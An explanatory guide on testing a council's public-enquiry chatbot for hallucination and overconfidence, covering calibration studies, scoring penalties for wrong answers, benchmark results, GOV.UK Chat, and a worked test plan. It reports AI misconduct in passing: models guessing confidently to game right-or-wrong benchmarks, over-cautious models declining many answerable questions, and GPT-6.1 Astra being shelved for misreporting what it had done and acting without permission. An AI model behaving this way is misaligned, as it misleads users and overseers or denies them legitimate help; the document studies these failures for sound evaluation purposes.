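The simplest method is to ask the chatbot for a percentage with each answer. The percentages fit straight into the formula, but they may be poor estimates. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, found calibration errors above 70% for every model they tested on 2,500 extremely hard academic questions. Their measure gave extra weight to large gaps. They had also rejected any question that leading models could answer, so accuracy was bound to be low and the gap large. The result shows that models could be very sure of wrong answers, but it greatly exaggerates how overconfident they would be about bin collections. Asking for a percentage also changes the conversation, since residents won't ask for one.

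Residents see the chatbot's wording, so an officer could sort replies into "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" by how they are worded, then check how often each kind is correct. But phrases that express confidence have no fixed numerical meaning. "This should normally apply" might be a real warning or a polite habit. The council can find out how people take such phrases by asking several readers to estimate, from the reply alone, how likely it is to be right.

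Officers can also ask the same question several times in new chats and count how often the answers agree. If the chatbot gives the appeal deadline as 14 days in four chats and 28 days in the fifth, its agreement is 80%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The disagreement between the answers shows that the model was guessing, which would not have been apparent from any one of them.

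Agreement between a chatbot's repeated answers can't expose an error that it makes every time. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have repeated most of its errors in this way in Humanity's First Exam.

People with technical access can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. Steyvers and colleagues did this, and they cite research that found it more accurate than asking the model how confident it is. But a council that buys a finished chatbot may not have this access, and residents won't. For the council's purposes, the chatbot's wording matters most, and asking the same question several times and comparing the answers is a good way to check whether that wording is justified.

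### What people think a chatbot knows

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge a chatbot's answers from its explanations. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, while a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants couldn't see the models' internal probabilities.

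Those probabilities were fairly informative. Given one correct answer and one wrong one, the correct answer had the higher probability about 75% of the time for the two older models and 78% for GPT-4o. For participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, the equivalent figure was only 59–60%, so the explanations left out information about which answers were doubtful. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

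In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to word their answers as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanations. Participants had less confidence in answers that began with "I am not sure", but more confidence when the explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones 34. The extra length didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

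The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording reflects its internal confidence by keeping only the cases in which the two happened to match. In these cases, participants gave better-calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests the gap is partly a problem of presentation, which a supplier could fix without making the model more knowledgeable.

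But better warnings did not help participants choose correct answers, because they lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right only 33% of the time. Unlike the participants, a resident who sees "I'm not sure about this" can ring the parking office. The warning needs to include that contact, or the resident may be no more able to find the correct answer than the participants were.

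The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to a 2026 chatbot. The models are old, and the researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of confidence, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. People who trusted a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would be making a smaller mistake. The effect of length is more likely to persist, because it comes from how people read.

### Why judges reward a sure tone

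Judges in a conversational test who don't check the facts are in much the same position as these participants, so a long reply with "I am sure" in it will seem to them more likely to be right. When judges vote for the answer they prefer, a confident wrong answer at least seems to offer the user something, compared with an honest "I don't know".

Written marking criteria don't necessarily solve this. WildBench, a benchmark of chat requests, uses an AI judge to score replies from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues point out that, under its criteria, an admission of ignorance may score lower than a "fair" reply that contains an invented fact. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that medical answers could contain clinically relevant hallucinations without losing any marks on a detailed list of criteria. A judge who misses an error has no reason to mark down the confident tone. Checking the same answers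 against retrieved documents caught some of the errors the criteria missed.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. A developer could therefore improve a chatbot's ratings while increasing its calibration error.

### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that ordinary benchmarks have the same effect even when the marking is perfectly accurate. Their explanation has two parts, one for each main stage of training.

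In the first stage, a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The charge for a permit on a particular street is a similar fact, which is one reason to give the council's chatbot documents to search.

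The second stage should teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know".

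If two models know the same things, but one admits its uncertainty and the other guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to build a model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few specialist hallucination tests won't be enough while the best-known benchmarks continue to penalise models for admitting uncertainty.

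### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it needs to be, and to take away points for wrong answers. If the confidence threshold is $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point. At 75% it costs 3, and at 90% it costs 9. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) School examiners have used similar penalties, for instance in earlier versions of the American SAT, to discourage blind guessing.

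Suppose that chatbots A and B each take a test of 100 questions with a threshold of 75%.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70 − (30 × 3) = −20 |
| Chatbot B | 65 | 5 | 30 | 65% | 65 − (5 × 3) = 50 |

Chatbot A scores 5 points higher than B on accuracy, but 70 points lower with the penalty for wrong answers. If both chatbots have the same information and their results differ only on the 30 questions that B declined, A guessed on those questions and got 5 right and 25 wrong. A would come out ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than a fifth of a point, and it is hard to imagine a penalty that small for a question about an appeal deadline.

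Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, so that everyone knows the rule and a model can adjust to it. Testers can then change the threshold and see whether the model becomes more cautious when errors are penalized more heavily. A well-behaved chatbot would answer nearly every question at a threshold of 10%, but only those it is very likely to get right at 90%. A practical advantage is that the model never has to produce a percentage.

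### Objections to the argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that the argument wrongly assumes models can choose whether to guess. A language model always computes a next token, and its design contains no separate mechanism for withholding an answer. On this view, changing the rewards cannot eliminate hallucination, because guessing is how the system works.

The description is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens and training can make it more likely. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities contain useful information about which answers are wrong, and training can use that information. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The objection establishes only the weaker claim that no change in scoring can guarantee a model will abstain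 at the right time.

It is harder to say how much of today's overconfidence comes from grading. The mathematics shows which policy earns the most points on a benchmark, but developers also train on human ratings and have commercial reasons to want a chatbot that answers. If users prefer confident replies, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive. Google's improvement between the two Gemini versions doesn't settle the question, because outsiders can't tell what changed in training.

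Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too simple. It puts a fee that is £1 out in the same category as an invented right of appeal, and it has no category for a reply that gives the correct fee but expresses doubt about a discount. They also say that scoring errors by the harm they would do is impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the use. The council has only one use to consider, so it can set different penalties for different topics. The penalties are still needed if the chatbot can search documents, because right-or-wrong grading in training rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

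### How AA-Omniscience scores errors and abstentions

Artificial Analysis, the company that compared the two Geminis, built its benchmark around a similar penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. The questions cover six fields, including law, health and business. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and each model answers every question once in its own words, without web search or other tools.

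Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. The net score, from −100 to 100, is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, this corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

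The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Chatbot A from the earlier example has a rate of 100%, although only 30 of its 100 answers were wrong. Chatbot B gave wrong answers to 5 of the 35 questions it failed to answer correctly, so its rate is 14%.

The table compares the two invented chatbots with real models. Artificial Analysis doesn't give the number of wrong answers in its summary, so those figures are calculated from the scores it gives.

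| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 40 | 100% |
| Chatbot B | 65% | 5% | 30% | 60 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (original version) | 56% | about 40% | about 4% | 16 | about 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (original version) | 55% | about 22% | about 23% | 33 | about 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | 67 | over 50% |
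| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 45–66% | 1–2% | 33–53% | 43–64 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and the highest net score in late 2026. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). Carbon's accuracy must therefore be at least 45%, but it can't be much above 66%, because the model would then have been among the top three on net score.

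Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 1 point, Fable comes first. With a penalty of 9 points, which corresponds to a 90% threshold, Fable would score about −29, while Carbon would score at least 24. These comparisons are rough, because a model warned about a heavy penalty might have declined more questions. They still show why the council can't simply choose the model at the top of the table. If wrong deadlines are its main worry, a model that gives fewer correct answers but rarely guesses could be the safer choice.

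In earlier results, too, the most accurate model did not have the highest net score. In a ranking from before Fable 5.2's release, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, at 67%, but GPT-6 Astra ahead on net score, by 44 to 43. Before that, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but came third on net score, with 20.

Models have improved quickly overall. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive net score, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Fable 5.2's score of 67 is more impressive because the new version is harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, which lowered most models' scores. But much of the improvement comes from models knowing more, so a higher net score doesn't necessarily mean a model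 has become better at recognising what it doesn't know.

Some prominent scores now take caution into account, as Kalai and colleagues had asked. Artificial Analysis' main index of model intelligence gives a 10% weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to avoiding hallucination, although several of its other tests still mark answers simply as right or wrong. The company's newer Decision Index, for models that choose between set options, goes further by scoring confidence. Every correct answer scores above 50 out of 100 and every wrong one below 50, and the model's confidence moves the score within each half (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A confident mistake therefore scores lower than a hesitant one.

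### Chatbots that hedge too much

A chatbot that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. In practice, the lowest rate in the earlier edition of the AA-Omniscience ranking was 1%, and it belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little knowledge. The council should therefore check how many questions a model answered correctly before accepting a low hallucination rate.

Larger models can be too cautious as well. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, an older model, declined to answer 45% of the questions in a knowledge test. At that rate, 13,500 of the council's 30,000 annual enquiries would go back to staff. GPT-5 declined 13% and was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, or 55.7% of all the questions. A supplier could honestly quote either figure, so the council needs to know both the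 accuracy on attempted questions and the share attempted.

The right amount of caution depends on what happens after the chatbot declines. Kalai and colleagues give an abstention 0 points, but a resident may gain or lose something from it. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and an abstention is worth $h$, the chatbot should answer only when

$$p > \frac{h + c}{1 + c}.$$

With a penalty of 3 and an abstention worth nothing, the threshold is 75%, as before. If an officer answers declined enquiries correctly the next day, an abstention might be worth 0.6, which raises the threshold to 90%. If residents have nobody to ask and usually give up, an abstention might be worth −0.4, which lowers the threshold to 65%. A council with a well-staffed enquiry desk can therefore use a more cautious chatbot than one that has just closed its desk.

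Hedging can also be useless when the chatbot does answer. Some chatbots end every reply with a line like "Please check this with the council." This warning may protect the supplier, but residents will soon learn to ignore it. The table shows three invented chatbots that each give 180 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

| Where the chatbot adds a warning | Chance that an answer with a warning is wrong | Chance that an answer without one is wrong |
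|---|---|---|
| On 14 of the wrong answers and 18 of the correct ones | 44% | 4% |
| On all 200 answers | 10% | no such answers |
| On none of the answers | no such answers | 10% |

The selective warnings help residents decide which answers to check, because an answer with a warning is about 12 times as likely to be wrong as an answer without one. A chatbot that warns about everything gives residents no more help in finding the 20 errors than one that never warns them.

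The council can test for both failures with one set of questions. Staff could write 40 questions that the council's documents answer clearly and 20 that they don't answer, such as the price of a permit that doesn't exist or the rules for a street in the neighbouring borough. The chatbot should answer the 40 directly. For the 20, it should say that it can't answer or point out the mistake in the question. It is too cautious if it declines ten of the 40, and overconfident if it invents answers to ten of the 20. Staff should mix the questions together and word them similarly so that the phrasing doesn't reveal which kind each one is.

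They could then give the replies to colleagues from other departments, without the reference answers, and ask them how likely each reply is to be right. This copies Steyvers and colleagues' experiment and tests the warnings on people who don't already know the rules. If these readers are as confident about the wrong replies as about the correct ones, the supplier needs to change the wording. Staff should also try a version with shorter replies, because a long explanation can make readers more confident without giving them a better reason to be.

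## Writing a verdict of fitness for a stated use

Once the council has tested its chatbot for factual errors and overconfidence, it will have error rates that vary by topic and wording. A useful verdict summarizes them in a claim with stated limits that a later test could contradict. "It works" is too vague to test in this way. The table gives an example verdict in seven parts, with invented details.

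| Part of the claim | What the council might write |
|---|---|
| Product version | Release 4.2, in the chat window on the council's website, with the same documents and settings as in the test |
| Users | Residents who write in English, with no officer reading along |
| Tasks | Questions about bin collections, libraries and opening hours |
| Tolerated error rate | Minor mistakes in at most 5% of answers, harmful ones in at most 1% |
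| Cost of an error | Usually a wasted trip or a missed collection |
| Safeguards | A link to the relevant council page in every answer, and a button that passes the question to an officer |
| Expiry date | 31 October 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the model |

This claim doesn't cover fines, or residents who write in Polish, so the council would need more evidence before using the chatbot for either.

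### Four steps from answers to a decision

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational testing, developed argument-based validation, a method for defending such claims. In Kane's view, validity belongs to a particular use of test results, not to the test itself. The tester writes down every step of the reasoning from the answers to the decision, then looks for evidence for each one.

| Step | What the council assumes | Evidence it needs |
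|---|---|---|
| From observed answers to a score | The marks show whether the answers were right. | Written reference answers, and two officers who agree on the marks |
| From the score to similar questions | The chatbot would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. | A large enough random sample, with some repeats and rewordings |
| From similar questions to real use | Residents will get equally good answers and act on them correctly. | Tests in the live chat window, and trials with residents |
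| From real use to a decision | The remaining mistakes are acceptable for this use. | The cost of each kind of mistake, a comparison with the present service, and proof that the safeguards work |

Strong evidence for one step can't make up for a gap in another. The original trial had some evidence for the first step, since staff read the answers and found no mistakes, and a little for the second. It had none for the other two. Asking another 500 questions of the same kind would have strengthened the evidence only for the second step.

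The US standards institute, NIST, examines that step in its report AI 800-3. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on the test questions, from generalised accuracy, its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. ExecutiveGov notes that the two can differ and need different calculations. Suppose a chatbot always fails the same 9 of 300 questions. It will score 97% every time staff repeat the test, so they can be sure of its benchmark accuracy. But its generalised accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points, because another 300 questions might have included more or fewer that it fails. The council needs to know the generalised accuracy, so it should ask which of the two a supplier's margin of error refers to.

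### Writing down the assumptions

Testers often leave the assumptions behind the third step unstated. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing them down and sorting them into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that patients describe their symptoms as a doctor would. Testers can check these by collecting real conversations, and can often improve the benchmark to match those conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens beyond the conversation, for example that patients follow good advice. A benchmark can't check these because it doesn't record what people do afterwards.

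Raman and colleagues applied this to the Oxford study, in which models alone named a relevant medical condition about 95% of the time, but people using them did so only 34% of the time. They treated the gap as a sum:

$$R_B - R_D = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Here $R_B$ is accuracy on the benchmark, $R_D$ is accuracy in use, and $\Gamma_a$ is the loss that comes from assumption $a$. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when patients' own wording replaced the doctors', and to 64% when the exchange ran over several messages. These two task assumptions account for 31 points. The remaining 30 points, from 64% to 34%, came from outcome assumptions, chiefly that the model's answer would become the patient's answer. On this estimate, a better benchmark could have revealed only about half of the loss.

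The split is approximate. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations by the Oxford team's count, which would make the split 26 and 35 points. Some of the outcome share may come from the scoring, which favoured longer lists of conditions. Raman and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration from one study and warn that the size of each loss depends on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed.

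A study of health workers shows why approval is a risky substitute for outcomes. The workers thought more highly of notes written with a chatbot's help, but they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

Raman and colleagues propose recording all this in a "BenchmarkCard". The benchmark's designers state their assumptions, and each buyer notes whether those assumptions hold in their own case. The council could make one for its 20-question trial.

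| Assumption | Kind | Does it hold on the public website? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents word questions as staff do. | Task | No | Use past enquiries. |
| Residents give all the details at once. | Task | Often not | Spread the details over several messages. |
| The demonstration version behaves like the live one. | Task | Unknown | Test in the live chat window. |
| Residents understand the answer and act on it. | Outcome | Unknown | Give residents a situation and record what they would do. |
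| Residents who press thumbs-up got the right answer. | Outcome | Doubtful | Compare the ratings with later appeals and complaints. |

Raman and colleagues argue that the card can help even competent buyers, who may know about two differences without knowing which matters more. In their analysis, spreading the conversation over several messages reduced performance more than patients' wording did, so a buyer can test that first. They haven't yet shown that the cards lead to better decisions, but a table like this takes only an afternoon to write.

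### How the UK government extended GOV.UK Chat

The closest published parallel to the council's decision is GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from guidance on the UK government's website. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the first trial. Colleagues tried to break the system, a dozen users tested it, and then the service invited 1,000 people to use it. In a survey with 157 responses, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But experts who checked a sample judged the answers not accurate enough for a government website and found a few cases of made-up information. Some users also dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The Government Digital Service kept working on the chatbot instead of launching it.

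Later, the government tried the chatbot with small businesses. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reported that good results could eventually lead to a rollout across the whole website. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people used a web version in one pilot and 641 used an app version in another. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published content, and many of those that failed were incomplete.

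Users' ratings, by comparison, barely changed from the first trial. In the app survey, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. With only 45 responses, the margin of error on the 73% is about 13 points, so the survey could have missed a real improvement. Still, the ratings alone would have given little reason to think the chatbot had become more accurate.

The pilots also showed that some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question, so the service made the chatbot ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12 get none. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the team prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one. The team judges changes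 by six criteria, including completeness, reliability and whether answers stick to the retrieved guidance, and tries to improve at least one without making the others worse.

The release was gradual too. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says the chatbot appeared in the government's app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. Over the following weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, and it performed as well as in the pilot. The official launch came on 14 May. The chatbot links to the original guidance, tells users when to check it and doesn't try to give advice.

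Outside testers soon found harmful mistakes. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, describes a test that month. The chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, but tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe tax. When asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension must repay a winter heating payment, it began with a confident "No", although the answer depends on the person's total income. It then suggested checking the threshold, but a hurried reader might have stopped at the first line.

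LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90%, though it acknowledged that its sample was small. Its estimate and the overall figure could both be right, because accuracy on one topic can be lower than the average across all topics. The government's decision to expand in stages looks sound, and the council could do the same. But in a single accuracy figure, an incomplete answer about passports counts the same as a wrong answer about a tax bill, so the council should set separate limits by topic and by harm.

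### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

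When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025, it let good test scores and happy users outweigh its testers' unease. This time it treated two poor results as reasons to stop, whatever the model's other strengths. If it had averaged all the scores, better writing could have compensated for more deception. OpenAI already had a similar rule for internal use. Its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment test that can block a model before staff use it.

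A council rule against invented appeal deadlines would work the same way. A chatbot that can issue permits or refunds would also need a test of whether it exceeds its authority, which a chatbot that only answers questions has few opportunities to do.

### NIST's guidance and secret test questions

NIST publishes voluntary guidance on how to test and leaves the decision to the buyer. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 covering three stages: choosing the objective and the benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but suggests they may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. According to ExecutiveGov, evaluators should state their uncertainty and avoid claiming more than the test supports.

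Researchers at Princeton University responded to the draft by arguing that accuracy is necessary but not enough, and asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), may suit the council better. It was published for comment in August and sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests around their own goals.

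If the supplier provides its own test report, Corporate Compliance Insights suggests asking what the test was meant to find out, why the testers chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test.

Test results also lose value if developers have seen the questions. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that grades models on its own data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) says that withholding the data from models before testing should make the results more objective than those of ordinary public benchmarks. In August 2026 Google DeepMind piloted double-blind evaluation, another guard against leaks.

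The council can keep its questions from the supplier and the supplier's name from the officers who mark the answers. However, the questions may end up in the supplier's logs as soon as staff type them into the chatbot, so the contract should forbid the supplier from using test conversations to adjust the product.

### The council's limits and test plan

The completed example is invented. The council first separates minor mistakes, which waste a resident's time, from harmful ones, which could make the resident lose money or a legal right. It then marks 300 of last year's replies from officers by the same rules to find out what it already tolerates. Twelve replies have minor mistakes and two have harmful ones.

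The error limits are 5% for minor mistakes and 1% for harmful ones. The chatbot passes only if the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate for each type is below the limit for that type. Even if its average is good, a single invented extension to an appeal deadline rules out unsupervised use for appeals.

| Part of the test | Size | What the council wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random past enquiries from three groups of topics | 500 from each group, each asked once | How often does the chatbot make mistakes? |
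| Enquiries in several wordings | 40 enquiries, four wordings, four times each | Are the mistakes fixed or random? |
| Questions that might provoke an invented deadline | Ten questions, 30 times each | Does it break the rule on deadlines? |
| Everyday and permit problems for residents to solve | 100 residents with the chatbot, 100 with the present website | Do residents end up doing the right thing? |
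| Draft replies about fines, for officers to correct | 60 drafts, 30 with a planted harmful mistake | Do officers catch the mistakes? |

A second officer independently marks 300 of the answers to check the scoring.

### The results and the verdict

The table gives the results for the random enquiries.

| Topics | Share of enquiries | Minor mistakes in 500 answers (upper limit) | Harmful mistakes in 500 answers (upper limit) |
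|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, libraries and opening hours | 55% | 12 (3.9%) | 0 (0.6%) |
| Permits and charges | 30% | 15 (4.6%) | 4 (1.8%) |
| Fines, appeals and tax arrears | 15% | 20 (5.8%) | 9 (3.1%) |

Harmful mistakes occur in only about 0.5% of answers when topics are weighted by their number of enquiries. A council that looked only at this average might have approved the chatbot for everything. Only the first group passes when each topic is judged separately. Permits fail even though only four of the 500 answers (0.8%) contained harmful mistakes, because that result can't rule out a true rate above the 1% limit.

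All four harmful mistakes about permits concern carers. Results from the repeated questions suggest that this kind of weakness is stable, since the chatbot gets all 16 answers right for 36 of the 40 enquiries, and in three of the other four it fails the same wording every time. The deadline questions are enough to decide the verdict on appeals, because the chatbot invents an extension in two of the 300 answers.

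Of the 100 residents who use the chatbot, 86 choose the right course of action, compared with 78 of the 100 who use the website. Allowing for chance, the chatbot could be from about 3 percentage points worse to 19 points better. The council had decided beforehand to accept a result up to 5 points worse, so the chatbot passes this part.

Officers catch 27 of the 30 planted mistakes. If they also miss 10% of the harmful mistakes in real drafts about fines, the share containing a harmful mistake falls from 1.8% of drafts to about 0.2% of the replies they send. Even if both rates are at their upper limits (3.1% of drafts with a harmful mistake, and 24% of those missed), about 0.7% of replies will contain one.

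The supplier then sets the chatbot to hand all questions about carers' permits, fines, appeals and arrears to an officer. Staff test the new version with 500 fresh questions about other permits and charges. They find 14 minor mistakes and one harmful one, with upper limits of 4.3% and 0.9%, so the chatbot now passes. They also ask 300 questions on the excluded topics. The chatbot hands over 299 and answers the other correctly.

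| Use | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public answers about bins, libraries and opening hours | Approved | Every answer links to the relevant council page. |
| Public answers about permits and charges, except carers' permits | Approved | The chatbot states the date from which a charge applies. |
| Public answers about carers' permits | Refused for now | The supplier may ask for a new test after correcting the fault. |
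| Public answers about fines, appeals and arrears | Refused | The chatbot exceeds both limits and invents deadlines. |
| Draft replies about fines, appeals and arrears | Approved | An officer checks every deadline and amount before sending. |
| Issuing permits or refunds | Refused | Staff haven't tested it. |

The council can now replace "it works" with a claim it can defend: "From 1 May to 31 October 2027, release 4.2 may answer residents' questions in English on the approved topics through the council's website. In tests, the rate of minor mistakes was below 5% and the rate of harmful ones was below 1%, at 95% confidence. The chatbot must refer all other topics to an officer."

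### Monitoring and withdrawal

Error rates can rise after a pilot. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that spot checks of an AI tool the UK Home Office uses to summarise asylum cases found higher error rates than the pilot had. From April to July, experts checked 0.3% of the summaries. A random 0.3% sample can still measure the average error rate if there are enough summaries in total, but it can't protect the people whose summaries nobody checked.

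The council's chatbot will answer about 2,000 enquiries a month on the approved topics. Each month an officer marks 100 of these at random, and the council suspends the chatbot if two or more contain harmful mistakes. If the true rate of harmful mistakes is 0.2%, this check will cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 3%, the check has an 80% chance of detecting this in any one month. If the rate is exactly 1%, the chance is 26% in any one month and 84% over the six months.

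The council also suspends the chatbot immediately if anyone confirms that it invented a deadline, or if the supplier changes the model, its settings or its document search without a new test. Every month, the council plants a few mistakes in the chatbot's answers to officers drafting replies, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. The approval lapses on 31 October unless the council renews it using new evidence.

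### When a short trial is enough

The obvious objection is cost. Marking the 3,240 chatbot answers at two minutes each takes about 108 hours, the second officer needs another ten hours, and writing 400 reference answers takes about 67. At £30 an hour, plus a £10 voucher for each of the 200 residents, this comes to 25p for each of the year's 30,000 enquiries, or about £7,500 in total, which few organisations would spend on a minor convenience.

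Raman and colleagues reply to a similar objection that checking task assumptions takes only a few samples, and that the work is limited and comes at the start. They're right about task assumptions, and collecting some past enquiries takes little effort. Outcome assumptions are harder to check because doing so may require a study with real users. Raman and colleagues would test only those that could have a large effect and lack evidence from earlier research.

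The council can estimate whether further testing is worthwhile by working out how much undetected mistakes could plausibly cost:

$$\text{possible yearly loss} = N \times p_u \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of uses a year, $p_u$ is the upper limit on the error rate after the short trial, and $c$ is the cost of a mistake. Suppose staff want the chatbot to suggest headlines for internal newsletters. They would use it 2,000 times a year, and a bad suggestion would waste about 50p of somebody's time. After 20 good suggestions the upper limit is 13.9%, so the possible loss is about £139 a year. A £7,500 test would be absurd.

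The council receives 4,500 enquiries a year about fines, and a mistake might cost a resident £70. With the same 20 good answers, the possible loss is nearly £44,000. This figure is pessimistic because many mistakes would be minor, but it easily justifies the full test. Questions about bins fall in between. With 16,500 enquiries on everyday topics and a cost of £2 per mistake, the possible loss is about £4,600. The council might therefore mark 300 answers, for about £300 plus the cost of the reference answers, and skip the residents' exercise.

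A short trial is therefore enough when mistakes do little harm, users notice them at once and can easily undo them, and the real task closely resembles the trial. Using the chatbot to suggest headlines meets these conditions because the staff read every suggestion and can ignore the bad ones. A short trial is no longer enough if they start asking the same chatbot about employment law.
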